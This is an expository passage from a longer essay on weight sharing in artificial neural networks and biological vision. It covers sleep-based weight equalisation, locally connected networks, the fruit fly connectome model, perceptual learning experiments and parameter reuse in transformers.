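The first part of the rule weakens the synapses carrying the input when the neuron responds more strongly than the average of its group, and strengthens them when it responds more weakly. Hebbian learning strengthens a synapse when there is joint activity on both sides of it. This rule is anti-Hebbian because joint activity above the average weakens the synapse. The second part pulls the weights back towards their starting values, with a strength set by γ. That keeps the phase from erasing what the group learned while awake, even when the inputs are noisy.

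If the input patterns are varied enough and γ is small, every neuron's weights end up close to the group's original average. For example, suppose three neurons start with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the same weight, the inputs are independent and equally strong, and γ is 0.1. The weights settle at about 0.47, 0.50 and 0.53.

To apply the rule, the brain needs to give distant neurons identical input. The proposed solution is lateral connections, which link neurons within the same layer. With filters three units wide, these connections would link every third neuron in the input layer and make the linked neurons fire together, so that the same three-unit pattern repeats along the whole row. In the next layer, lateral connections would run through an inhibitory neuron, which computes the group's average activity and subtracts it from each member's activity.

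The pattern repeats every third unit, so only every third output neuron belongs to the same group. In two dimensions, a 3 by 3 filter gives nine separate groups in each channel, so a channel can end up with nine slightly different filters instead of one. This has little effect on accuracy, since the network that equalised its weights after every batch scored within 2 points of the convolutional one.

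In a simulation of 100 neurons that received a new pattern every 150 milliseconds, the weights became nearly identical within minutes of simulated time. But to save computing time in the image experiments, the researchers did not simulate this process and instead set each group's weights directly to their average. The ImageNet results therefore show the benefit of making the weights exactly equal at regular intervals.

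The idea has some biological support. The visual system has lateral connections, which are strong between neurons that respond to similar features, and synapses change during sleep. The networks that equalised their weights every batch or every 10 batches also matched primate behaviour and recordings from primate visual areas better than the convolutional network did. They scored 0.396 and 0.385 on a combined measure called Brain-Score, against 0.357 for the convolutional network.

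But the scheme makes demanding assumptions about the brain. The lateral wiring has to be precise, which would require either genetic instructions or an earlier period of learning. This wiring plays no part in ordinary seeing, so the inhibitory neurons would have to be silent while the animal is awake. Layers need filters of the same size, and the brain has to equalise the filters one layer at a time or accept a slower, noisier process. The first cortical layer needs another area to generate repeating patterns. While awake, the network learned by backpropagation, the usual way of calculating how each weight should change. Pogodin and colleagues do not consider backpropagation biologically plausible, though the sleep phase would work with other learning methods.

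Timing is another difficulty. Equalising every 100 batches means once every 25,600 images, and even that interval left the network 9 points behind convolution. At roughly 10 images per second, a person takes in about 650,000 images in 18 waking hours, around 25 times as many. A nightly phase may therefore be too infrequent, although successive views of a scene are nearly identical and may push the weights apart less than the same number of unrelated photographs would. The researchers also expect slower learning to allow longer intervals.

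### Shifted copies of images

A simpler way to make filters alike is to show the network each image several times in slightly different places, so that filters at different positions receive the same features. Pogodin and colleagues tried this with a small residual network, shifting images by up to four pixels in each direction. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

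| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights only | 80.9% | 49.8% | 29.6% |
| With 4 shifted copies | 82.9% | 52.1% | 31.9% |
| With 8 shifted copies | 83.8% | 54.3% | 33.0% |
| With 16 shifted copies | 85.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% |
| Equalised every 100 batches | 82.0% | 52.8% | 37.1% |
| Equalised every 10 batches | 85.1% | 55.7% | 37.4% |
| Equalised every batch | 87.4% | 58.7% | 41.6% |
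| Convolutional | 88.3% | 59.2% | 38.6% |

Sixteen shifted copies closed between half and two thirds of the gap. On the two CIFAR collections, this was about as good as equalising the weights every 10 batches, but on TinyImageNet it was clearly worse. Training without the extra copies, but for four to eight times as long and with a much smaller learning rate, did no better than ordinary training. The team did not try shifted copies on ImageNet because training with 16 copies would have taken almost three months on its computers.

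Ott and colleagues obtained a much more favourable result, but their locally connected network had far more training data than the convolutional network they compared it with. On CIFAR-10, the locally connected network labelled 77 percent of test images correctly with 4,050,000 shifted images available for training, while the convolutional network labelled 70 percent correctly with only the 50,000 originals. When both used the originals, the convolutional network was ahead by 70.3 to 67.8 percent.

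Training on shifted images would probably have improved the convolutional network too, but the researchers did not report testing this. The fully connected layers at the end of such a network can become tuned to objects in particular places. When the researchers shifted the test images, the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 70 to 60 percent, while the locally connected network trained on shifted images lost only about a point. The experiment shows that a network can learn to cope with shifts without sharing weights, but it doesn't show that separate weights are better when both networks have the same data. The convolutional network's 70 percent was also low compared with the scores of over 88 percent that convolutional networks reached on the same collection in experiments by Neyshabur and by Pogodin and colleagues.

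Ott and colleagues also found that training on shifted images gave filters at different positions roughly the same weights. A version in which each filter lacked a random 10 percent or so of its connections did as well as the complete one, after the researchers added filters to keep the number of parameters about the same. A brain may therefore get much of the benefit of repeating circuits even if the copies are not exact.

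The two teams disagree about whether natural vision supplies enough shifted images. Ott and colleagues think it does, because objects, the head and the eyes all move. Pogodin and colleagues reply that an animal sees only a handful of shifts of any one image. Both could be right, because filters in two places can become alike without receiving the same image. They need enough examples of the same kinds of features, and a moving eye provides those over months even if no single view recurs many times. Having only a handful of shifts would limit an animal more if it had to learn from a short period of experience.

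### Learned wiring and local learning rules

If the advantage of convolution comes from knowledge built into the wiring, a network might be able to acquire that knowledge from data. Neyshabur trained a fully connected network with β-LASSO, a method that aggressively sets small weights to zero. The remaining connections were mostly local, though sparser within each neighbourhood than in an ordinary convolutional filter. The network reached 85.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.6 percent for the best earlier fully connected network and 85.9 percent for the shallow locally connected network after long training.

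This network learned which connections to keep, but it didn't learn to share weights. Neyshabur's theoretical analysis suggests why sharing could be harder to discover. A network that shares weights stores fewer of them, but it must also store which connections share each weight. Sharing therefore reduces the total storage only if that pattern is simple, as it is in convolution. In Neyshabur's experiments, local wiring helped more than weight sharing, so a brain that could learn local wiring would gain the larger benefit.

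Nearly all of these networks learned by backpropagation, so their results may overstate how well the brain could learn without weight sharing. In Bartunov and colleagues' locally connected ImageNet network, the learning method mattered more than weight sharing did. When they replaced backpropagation with more biologically plausible methods, the error rate rose from 71 percent to 93 percent with one method and to 98 or 99 percent with several others.

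*Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (Uzun, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) made some progress on small images with a locally connected CorInfoMax network. This type of network has lateral connections, and its activity settles over several steps before each adjustment of the weights. Each synapse inside the network changes according to the activity of the sending unit, the sensitivity of the receiving unit, and a signal derived from the network's final error and broadcast to every layer. The network was trained on one image at a time. It had eight locally connected stages followed by two fully connected ones, with about 6 million weights between its layers. A version with shared weights would need about half a million.

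The locally connected network labelled 72.0 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, averaged over five runs. A fully connected network of the same type, trained with a somewhat different recipe, reached 60.2 percent, which again suggests that local wiring helps a great deal. A convolutional network trained by backpropagation reached 78.5 percent, but the 6.5-point difference combines the effects of weight sharing, the learning method and a different architecture. The result shows that useful learning is possible without shared weights or backpropagation. Uzun and colleagues did not test the locally connected network on anything as difficult as ImageNet, where earlier methods of this kind failed.

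### The price in data and synapses

Removing weight sharing added 7 percent to the parameters of Neyshabur's shallow network but multiplied those of the half-width ResNet-18 by more than 100. The effect of weight sharing on the amount of training data needed is much less certain. Theoretical results suggest that sharing reduces it by a factor of up to the number of positions, but no experiment here measured this directly by adding new photographs until an unshared network matched the accuracy of a shared one.

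On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the number of shifted copies, from 4 to 16, added about one percentage point, which left a gap of 3.3 points. If that rate continued, the network would need more than 100 copies of each image to close the gap, but shifts of up to four pixels in each direction allow only 81 different ones. Larger shifts or new photographs would probably be necessary. Enough data seems likely to close the gap on images this small, but the amount needed would be large.

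A brain might see enough images to learn some layers even if every position had to learn separately from a full training set. In a ResNet-50 with a million-position image, the last group of convolutional layers would have about 1,000 positions. If each needed as many images as ImageNet contains, the total would be about 1.3 billion, or between five and six years of seeing at 230 million images a year. Earlier layers have far more positions, up to 250,000 in the first one, which would take more than 1,000 years by the same calculation. Brains clearly don't need that long. Early filters are simple enough to learn from far fewer than a million examples, and neighbouring positions receive similar input. The calculation could also underestimate the time needed, because ImageNet's photographs come with labels and most of what a child sees does not.

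These experiments suggest that the unshared count is closer to a minimum than a best guess when estimating size. The half-width ResNet-18 was 17 points less accurate with several hundred million separate weights than with about 3 million shared ones. No one knows how many extra synapses a brain would need to make up such a loss, because none of these researchers enlarged an unshared network until it matched the convolutional one on large photographs. A brain that equalised its weights during sleep could avoid most of the loss but would need extra synapses for the lateral wiring.

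## Whether biological vision repeats its circuits

The locally connected networks in those experiments began with random weights and had to learn their filters separately at every position. An animal may start much better off, because the same genes can guide the growth of a circuit throughout its visual system. The copies may therefore already resemble one another before the animal sees anything.

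Copies of a circuit in a brain drift apart as they learn, unless something like the sleep phase that Pogodin and colleagues proposed makes them match again. This doesn't imply that a brain cannot grow matching copies in the first place, though the statement that a brain cannot share weights combines both claims. Growing the copies requires no signals between them, and if the circuit changes little afterwards, nothing has to keep them equal. A model of such a circuit would need to store only one copy.

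### The columns of the fruit fly

Repetition is easiest to see in the fruit fly. Each eye consists of about 800 small units called ommatidia, each of which has its own lens and points in a slightly different direction. According to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), a map of the neurons and synapses in an entire fly brain, the ommatidia correspond to columns of neurons arranged in a hexagonal lattice. This lattice repeats in successive regions of the optic lobe, the part of the brain behind each eye.

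Many types of neuron occur once in every column. This resembles a convolutional network, with a column as a position on the feature map and a cell type as a channel. A filter corresponds to the connections from one cell type to another at particular distances across the lattice of columns.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a working model based on this resemblance. They used electron microscope reconstructions of parts of the optic lobe, one of which covered seven columns, to estimate how many synapses link each pair of cell types at each distance. They then repeated this pattern across 721 columns. The model has 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections, each of which joins two neurons and can stand for several synapses.

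The weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is the product of three numbers:

$$w_{ij} = \alpha\,\sigma\,N$$

N is the number of synapses in the connection, and σ is +1 if they excite the receiving neuron or −1 if they inhibit it. The third number, α, is the strength of a single synapse, which is the same for all connections between the same two cell types. Ten synapses from an Mi1 neuron to a T4 neuron are therefore twice as strong as five synapses from another Mi1 neuron to another T4 neuron, but five synapses from a Tm3 neuron to a T4 neuron may have a different strength.

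Training adjusted only α and the resting voltage and response time of each cell type. The model has 604 pairs of connected cell types, each with its own α. It treats one large neuron as two types, which gives 65 resting voltages and 65 response times. The total is 734 free parameters.

This is a small number for 1.5 million connections, but it leaves out the model's 604 signs, which are mostly based on the chemical signals the cells use, and its 2,355 synapse counts. Including these brings the total to 3,693. Lappalainen and colleagues calculated how many parameters they would have had to train if they had known less about the anatomy.

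| What the model takes as given | Parameters left to find |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the wiring | about 2.2 billion |
| All columns are identical | about 3 million |
| Connections reach at most five columns | about 385,000 |
| Only 604 pairs of cell types connect | about 55,000 |
| The synapse counts and signs | 734 |

Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. Treating the columns as identical divides the number of parameters by 721, the number of columns. The rest of the reduction comes from measurements of a real fly, which an engineer starting from scratch would not have.

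Weight sharing is easier to see in the 2,355 synapse counts. The model uses each one in about 640 connections, slightly fewer than 721 because some filters extend past the edge of the lattice. ResNet-50 uses each parameter in 150 to 160 connections when it processes an ordinary image. Treating the fly model's 1.5 million connections as parameters would overstate its parameter count by a factor of about 410, even if its parameters include every sign and synapse count.

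### Predictions and a control study

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model to estimate how each part of a scene was moving in clips from the animated film *Sintel*. A small convolutional network computed the estimates from the activity of the model's neurons. It received their activity from only one moment at a time, so the neurons had to detect the motion. Training used no recordings from flies, so the team could test the ten best versions against 26 published studies of real neurons.

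Some visual neurons respond more strongly when a scene brightens and others when it darkens. Experiments had established this preference for 32 cell types. The median prediction of the ten versions was right for all 32, and the version that was best at the motion task got 30 right. The models also predicted that T4 neurons respond to moving bright edges and T5 neurons to moving dark ones, as they do in flies. They were wrong about Tm4, which responded to a brief flash with a rise in voltage instead of a fall.

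Even without training, models with the measured wiring and random values for the free parameters accurately predicted whether cells prefer brightening or darkening, though they predicted responses to motion poorly. The 50 trained versions split into three groups over a cell type called T4c, which responds to upward motion in flies. One group predicted this correctly, another predicted a preference for downward motion, and the third predicted no preference. Their average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group did best by a very small margin.

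The close match with recordings suggests that treating all columns as identical does little harm in a model of motion detection. It doesn't show that the columns are identical, because that is an assumption of the model.

It also doesn't show that the fly's wiring is especially good for learning. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) compared the fly model with randomly wired networks that had the same number of neurons and connections. When both started from fresh parameter values, the random network's error was 0.002 lower. The fly's wiring had seemed much better in an earlier comparison, with an error of 0.514 after five training steps against 0.698 for random wiring, but both networks had started with values from a model already trained with the fly's wiring. With fresh values, the fly network still had slightly lower activity, which might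 save energy in a brain, but that advantage vanished when the random network preserved each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections.

Dhiman's study is a useful warning about unfair comparisons, but it covers only the start of training. Its networks trained for five or ten steps on one simple task, whereas Lappalainen and colleagues trained theirs for about 250,000. The stricter form of rewiring made 250,000 swaps of two connections each, so it can have changed at most a third of the 1.5 million connections. The rewired networks also still had only 734 trainable parameters, so the experiment could not show what would happen without parameter sharing.

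### Differences between columns

Development can copy some wiring very precisely. In the first stage of the fly's visual system, the light-sensitive cells of each ommatidium must send their fibres to six different columns. *Imprecision in Vision* (Wernet and Silies, 2026), a review of variation in the fly's visual circuits, cites a count of one error in about 2,500 cells.

Wiring further from the eye is less uniform. Cornean, Molina-Obando and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity of synaptic connectivity in the fly visual system*, traced the inputs to 320 Tm9 neurons, a type that occurs once per column and helps to detect moving dark edges. Twenty cell types provided input in at least 5 percent of the columns, but the average Tm9 neuron received input from only seven or eight of them. Three types provided input in every column, and together they supplied about half of the synapses. Even the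 strongest input varied, averaging 25 synapses per column with a standard deviation of about 7.

Some of this variation may come from the method, because the researchers did not trace input cells that had fewer than three synapses with a Tm9 neuron. Tm9 is also unusually variable. Only four cell types provided input to more than half of the Tm9 neurons, compared with 12 for the similar type Tm1 and 14 for Tm2. But the irregular inputs do affect Tm9 neurons, which responded when Cornean and colleagues used light to activate two of these inputs.

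Motion detection, the task of the 734-parameter model, is probably the most repetitive part of fly vision. Wernet and Silies count only about 15 cell types that occur once in nearly every column, and most of these belong to the motion pathways. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* (2024) identifies many new cell types in the optic lobe, most with between 10 and 100 cells. A model that stored one copy of such a cell would reduce the parameters needed for that type by a factor of 10 to 100, instead of several hundred. Some regions, such as a band along the top of the eye that detects the polarisation of skylight, also have their own cell types.

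Whether a model would need separate parameters for all this variation depends on how the variation affects each column's operation. Wernet and Silies consider it possible that differently wired columns perform the same operation, in which case one stored circuit could replace them all. The artificial networks of Ott and colleagues tolerated similar gaps in their filters. But the columns may perform usefully different operations, and a single stored circuit would miss those differences.

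### How much wiring a genome can specify

A larger brain might have no alternative to general wiring rules. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one. It has about 3 billion letters, each of which can hold two bits of information, for a total of 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. Zador assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses. Naming the target of one synapse means picking one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need

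$$10^{14} \times \log_2 10^{11} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

This is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, and it doesn't include the strengths of the synapses. A tiny worm such as *Caenorhabditis elegans* doesn't have this problem. A table of which of its 302 neurons connect to each other would take about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million.

A genome can specify a large brain only with rules that apply to many neurons at once. For example, a rule that every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours would describe a grid of any size. Zador notes that real brains often seem to consist of repeating modules, and that neuroscientists have long speculated that the whole neocortex repeats one basic circuit with minor variations.

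Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how well a small set of rules can specify a network's weights. They gave every unit in a digit-reading network a binary label. A second, much smaller network used the labels of two units to calculate the weight of the connection between them. The digit reader had about 600,000 weights and the smaller network about 2,000 parameters, a 322-fold compression. With the calculated weights, the digit reader was right 94 percent of the time before any further training, compared with about 98 percent for a fully trained network. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 photographs, compressed 92-fold, reached 76 percent without further training, compared with 89 percent for the fully trained version.

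The digit reader was fully connected, so it had no filters that repeated across the image. A small genome therefore requires some regularity in the initial wiring, but not necessarily the repeated filters of a convolutional network. Many connections can also form at random, and these take up no space in the genome.

The argument also applies only to what an animal has before it learns. Through experience, synapses can store more information than the genome could ever hold, so the size of the genome doesn't limit the brain-equivalent size of an adult brain. Inherited wiring could, however, reduce the amount of experience a brain needs. Early filters that are nearly right from birth should need far fewer images than filters that start from random weights. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, though, inherited weights only gave the network a head start, after which it learned no faster than a network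 that had reached the same accuracy from random weights.

### Practice at one position

The human visual system learns throughout life, so experiments can test whether learning at one location in the visual field carries over to others. In a typical experiment, people judge the tilt of a small striped pattern off to one side while keeping their eyes on a fixed point, so that the pattern always falls on the same part of the retina. After several days of practice, they can detect smaller tilts. If the visual system shared its weights, as a convolutional layer does, the improved filters would immediately be available across the whole visual field.

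In early experiments, visual skills learned at one position often did not transfer to others. In 1995, Schoups and colleagues found that practice at judging tilt did not help at all when the pattern moved by 2.5 degrees, a little more than the width of a thumb at arm's length. Le Dantec and Seitz (2012), in *High Resolution, High Capacity, Spatial Specificity in Perceptual Learning*, trained people at 24 positions, which might have been enough for a general skill to develop. The trainees still did significantly better at those positions than at 12 untrained ones nearby.

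Other tasks gave very different results. In *The N2pc Is Increased by Perceptual Learning* (2012), people practised searching for a target on one side of the visual field. Their thresholds improved by 52 percent, and 83 percent of that improvement carried over to the other side. The paper suggests that differences in the patterns, the task and the training procedure may explain why its results disagree with those of Schoups and colleagues.

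Double training, a method introduced in 2008, showed that learning usually confined to one position can transfer to another. People practise one task at a first position and a different task at a second. Their improvement at the first task can then appear at the second position, where they never practised it. If the improvement came entirely from better filters at the first position, it should not have transferred.

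Stimulating the second position isn't always enough for learning to transfer there. In *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity* (2016), people practised judging whether two patterns lined up while another pattern flashed at a second position. The learning did not transfer, possibly because concentrating on the first position suppressed the response to the second. It did transfer when the experimenters hid the pattern at the second position from awareness, so that it couldn't compete for attention.

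Double training doesn't require the brain to copy synaptic strengths from one place to another. People may instead learn a general rule for the task in a later brain area, and they can use that rule at a new position once the neurons that respond to that position have been active. Some researchers think practice mostly changes how later areas interpret signals from early visual neurons, while others think the early neurons change too.

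For the same reason, learning that doesn't transfer to other positions is weaker evidence against shared weights than it seems. Suppose a convolutional network kept its filters fixed and learned a new task only in its fully connected last layers. Those layers have separate weights for each position, so practice with a pattern in one corner might not help in another, even though the network applies the same filters at every position. The experiments with people show that some stage of the visual system learns separately for different positions, but they don't show which one.

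### New objects at new positions

Most of these experiments involve differences so fine that people can barely see them. Everyday recognition usually doesn't depend on such fine differences. Someone who learns what an unfamiliar tool looks like when it lies to the right of where they are looking will usually recognise it on the left too.

Blything, Biscione and colleagues tested this in 2021, using eye tracking to keep new objects at one position on the retina while people learned them. People then recognised the objects with high accuracy after shifts of up to 18 degrees, seven times the distance at which Schoups and colleagues had found no transfer. Convolutional networks could do the same if they had first learned to classify other objects at many positions. People have had similar preparation, since they have seen many objects in every part of the visual field. They may already have general-purpose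 filters everywhere and need to learn only which combination of features identifies the new object.

Harder recognition tasks may still depend on position. Cochrane, Sekuler and Bennett, in *The Effect of Double Training on Position Transfer of Learning*, note that in earlier studies, practice at identifying particular faces and textures helped only with the trained images and positions. These tasks rely on the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where one might expect position to matter less. The contrast with the results for new objects suggests that the visual system has similar copies of its basic circuits for different positions, and that these copies can diverge when one position gets special practice.

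### Moving the eyes

People can also use one circuit on many parts of a scene by looking at them in turn. The eyes jump to a new point about three times a second. Each jump brings a different part of the scene to the fovea, the small central area of the retina where vision is sharpest, and the same synapses then process it. A brain can reuse a circuit over time in this way without weight sharing, but each part of the scene requires a new glance.

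Moving the eyes could save a large number of synapses. A person with normal eyesight can make out details about one sixtieth of a degree across. If vision were that sharp over an area of 150 by 120 degrees, the optic nerve would have to carry information about roughly 65 million positions. It has only about a million fibres, so moving the eyes might reduce the number of positions the brain handles at once by a factor of about 65. But the comparison with ResNet-50 shouldn't need another correction for this, because the figure of 80 billion connections was already based on an image with a million positions.

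Flies may do something similar on a smaller scale. Their eyes are fixed in the head, but researchers recently found that the retina moves. Wernet and Silies suggest that these movements could shift an image across columns with different wiring, so gaps in any one column would matter less.

An emphasis on the centre can also develop through learning. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, found that a network without weight sharing developed more varied filters in the middle of its layers than near the edges, even though nothing in its design favoured the middle. They compare this to the human visual system, which devotes more neurons to the centre of gaze. This works well because people turn their eyes towards whatever matters.

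### A network that learns different features in different places

The network in that preprint is the All-Topographic Neural Network, or All-TNN. It has six locally connected layers, each of which arranges its units on a flat sheet like the surface of the cortex. Training reduces the sum of two quantities:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{smooth}}$$

The first measures how badly the network classifies photographs. The second measures how much the weights of neighbouring units on the sheet differ, and α (unrelated to the α in the fly model) sets how much this matters. The penalty makes units similar to their neighbours, but units far apart can still learn completely different features.

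Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) published a revised version of the study under the same main title. They trained the networks on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. With the smoothness penalty, the first layer developed maps in which the preferred line angle changed gradually from unit to unit, much like those in the primary visual cortex. The last layer developed clusters of units that responded to faces, tools or scenes. A locally connected network trained without the penalty developed neither the maps nor the clusters.

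The filters varied most where the useful information was. When the team shifted all the training photographs towards the bottom right, the area with the most variety shifted too. The network also depended heavily on that area. At α = 10, disabling the quarter of units with the most varied surroundings cut accuracy from 36 percent to 10 percent, while disabling the quarter with the most uniform surroundings cut it only to 29 percent.

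To compare the networks with people, Lu and colleagues showed 30 participants objects from 16 categories at 25 positions on a screen. Each object appeared for 40 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that cut short further processing. For each category, this gave a map of how accurately people recognised the objects at each position. The table's third column gives the correlation between the networks' maps and the human ones. The fourth compares how the maps differ between categories, which removes any advantage the centre gives to all categories.

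| Network | Accuracy on ecoset | Match with human maps | Match with differences between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 43.2% | 0.096 | 0.020 |
| Locally connected | 36.9% | 0.235 | 0.081 |
| All-TNN, α = 1 | 34.5% | 0.292 | 0.070 |
| All-TNN, α = 10 | 36.0% | 0.306 | 0.185 |
| All-TNN, α = 100 | 35.8% | 0.333 | 0.153 |

Removing weight sharing more than doubled the match with the human maps, and the smoothness penalty increased it further. But all of the networks scored far below the maximum that the consistency of the human data would allow, which was 0.869 for the third column and 0.667 for the fourth. The result also depends on the training method. A version of the All-TNN that learned its features without category labels matched the human maps reasonably well, at 0.271, but did not match the differences between categories at all.

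The 2023 preprint instead correlates recognition accuracy with where objects usually appear in photographs. The correlations were 0.56 for people, 0.45 for the All-TNN and 0.23 for the convolutional network. The published paper does not include these figures among its main results. Its own correlations, 0.306 to 0.333, compare networks directly with people, so they are not corrections of the preprint's 0.45. The preprint's comparison also left out the locally connected network, so it couldn't separate the effect of removing weight sharing from that of the smoothness penalty.

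Both versions suggest that people recognise objects better in the places where those objects usually appear, and that a network with different filters in different places reproduces this better than a convolutional one. But people move their eyes, so an object near the top of a photograph could fall anywhere on the retina. The link between photographs and human experience is probably loose, which may be one reason the matches are low.

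If human filters differ usefully from place to place, dividing the visual cortex's synapse count by the number of positions would give too small a model. It is hard to tell how much too small, because a convolutional network might reproduce the human pattern with a modest number of extra parameters that adjust its filters for different positions. If the aim is only to recognise objects as accurately as possible, however, the results suggest that filters need not differ by position. The convolutional network stored each filter only once and scored at least 6 percentage points higher than any other network in the table.

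## Transformers and the parallel processing of sequences

The 2022 visual cortex estimate expresses doubt that weight sharing is the full explanation, because newer image models rely less on convolution and more on the transformer. Attention, the transformer's characteristic operation, lets every part of an image draw information from every other part. Whether the doubt is justified depends on how often a transformer uses each of its weights.

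### One layer, step by step

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as a translation system. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, 512 of them in the standard version. Write $x_i$ for the list at position i. A layer first multiplies each list by three matrices of weights:

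$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W^K, \qquad v_i = x_i W^V$$

The three results are the token's query, key and value. The layer then compares the query at position i with the key at every position j by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. After some rescaling, a function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These are the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, and the layer uses them to mix the values:

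$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Each token therefore collects most of its information from tokens whose keys match its query. The standard transformer makes eight such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, and a fourth matrix combines their results. Two more matrices then process each position separately. The first expands the position's list of 512 numbers to 2,048, the layer sets any negative results to zero, and the second shrinks the list back to 512.

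The layer uses the same six matrices at every position, and together they hold about 3.1 million weights. Vaswani and colleagues note that the last two are equivalent to convolutions with filters that cover a single position. If the text has 100 tokens, the layer uses each weight 100 times, which makes about 315 million connections. Doubling the length of the text doubles the number of connections but adds no weights. The next layer has its own matrices, so a standard transformer shares weights across positions but not across layers.

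Attention weights also determine how strongly one position affects another, but they are not parameters, because the layer recalculates them for every text. The connection counts below exclude them.

### Image patches

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the same design to photographs. Its Vision Transformer cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and treats each patch as a token. One matrix converts every patch into a list of numbers, and an extra token collects the information needed to label the image. The layers therefore use each of their weights 197 times per image. The main exception to sharing is a separate list of numbers for each position, which the network adds to the patch to mark its location. In the smallest version, these lists make up less than 0.2 percent of the parameters.

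A commenter on LessWrong replied to the author's doubt by arguing that transformers also share weights, but in a different way. Pogodin and colleagues agree that visual transformers still need weight sharing, because each layer applies the same weights to all patches. They add that a brain could equalise these weights through the sleep phase they propose for convolutional networks, by linking neurons at the same relative position in different patches.

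The commenter also explained why a brain would not feed the patches through one small circuit in turn. Neurons are slow, at perhaps 100 steps per second, and an animal has to react quickly. Passing 196 patches through a single circuit at that speed would take about two seconds for the first layer alone. To process the whole image at once, a brain needs separate synapses for each part of it, whereas a computer chip is fast enough to reuse the same weights.

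The published dimensions of the Vision Transformers are enough to calculate their unshared parameter counts. The table compares these counts with ResNet-50's, both for an ordinary image and for one with a million positions. For the visual cortex, it uses the anatomical estimate of 15 to 50 trillion synapses.

| Network | Parameters | Connections, ordinary image | Connections, million-position image | Synapses per connection, million-position image |
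|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 3.9 billion | 80 billion | 190–630 |
| Vision Transformer, Base | 86 million | 17 billion | 330 billion | 45–150 |
| Vision Transformer, Large | 307 million | 60 billion | 1.2 trillion | 13–42 |
| Vision Transformer, Huge | 632 million | 162 billion | 3.2 trillion | 5–16 |

The Base and Large versions use patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The Huge version uses patches of 14 by 14, so it divides an ordinary image into 256 patches and a million-pixel image into about 5,100.

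The move from convolution to attention therefore doesn't weaken the weight-sharing explanation. On an ordinary image, the Base version uses each parameter about 195 times on average, compared with about 150 for ResNet-50. For the Huge version at a million positions, sharing accounts for 3.7 of the 4.4 to 4.9 orders of magnitude between its parameter count and the synapse count of the visual cortex. The remaining gap is much smaller than for ResNet-50, mostly because the Huge version is a larger network.

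These figures have the same uncertainties as the ResNet-50 comparison, including whether to count positions or separate signals. They also omit the steps in which attention multiplies calculated values by one another. Those steps would add about two thirds to the total for the Huge version at a million positions.

### Locality without convolution

Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that transformers perform about as well as convolutional networks, and suggested that networks easily learn whatever convolution builds in. That is partly true of locality, the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Transformers that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. When trained on 14 million to 300 million images, the transformers matched or overtook the convolutional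 networks, because the extra data made up for their having less built-in knowledge of images.

Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, went further and treated every pixel as a token, which removes the last traces of locality. On CIFAR-100, a network with about 22 million parameters labelled 86.4 percent of test images correctly with single pixels, compared with 83.7 percent with 2-by-2 patches. On a low-resolution version of ImageNet, the accuracy of a network with about 300 million parameters rose from 75.6 to 76.9 percent.

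But these networks still applied the same weights to every pixel. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that removing both locality and weight sharing is not yet feasible. In Neyshabur's experiments, by contrast, local wiring helped small networks more than sharing did. Attention may explain the difference, since it lets a network work out from the data which pixels belong together.

The pixel experiments are also evidence that connections matter for performance. Switching from 2 by 2 patches to single pixels leaves the number of parameters almost unchanged but makes the network use each weight four times as often. The LeCun team's 1989 comparison was weaker evidence for this because the network with more connections also had more knowledge built in, whereas the pixel network has less than the patch network.

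### Learning from every position at once

Weight sharing has a different significance in text, because words arrive one after another. Transformers nevertheless process them all at once during training. *Beyond Language* (2024) illustrates this with the sentence "a teacher and you are a student". The program feeds in a start marker and all seven words together, and the network predicts what comes next at each of these eight positions. At "teacher", for example, the correct prediction is "and".

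A mask prevents the network from using later positions to make a prediction. It replaces the attention scores for those positions with minus infinity, which softmax turns into zero. The prediction at "teacher" can then depend only on the start marker, "a" and "teacher". One pass through the network gives eight predictions and eight errors. The program adds up the corrections from all eight positions and applies the total to the shared weights, as it does for a convolutional filter.

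Older language networks were mostly recurrent. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read so far. Each summary depends on the previous one, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 successive steps. In a transformer layer, the number of successive steps doesn't grow with the length of the text. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

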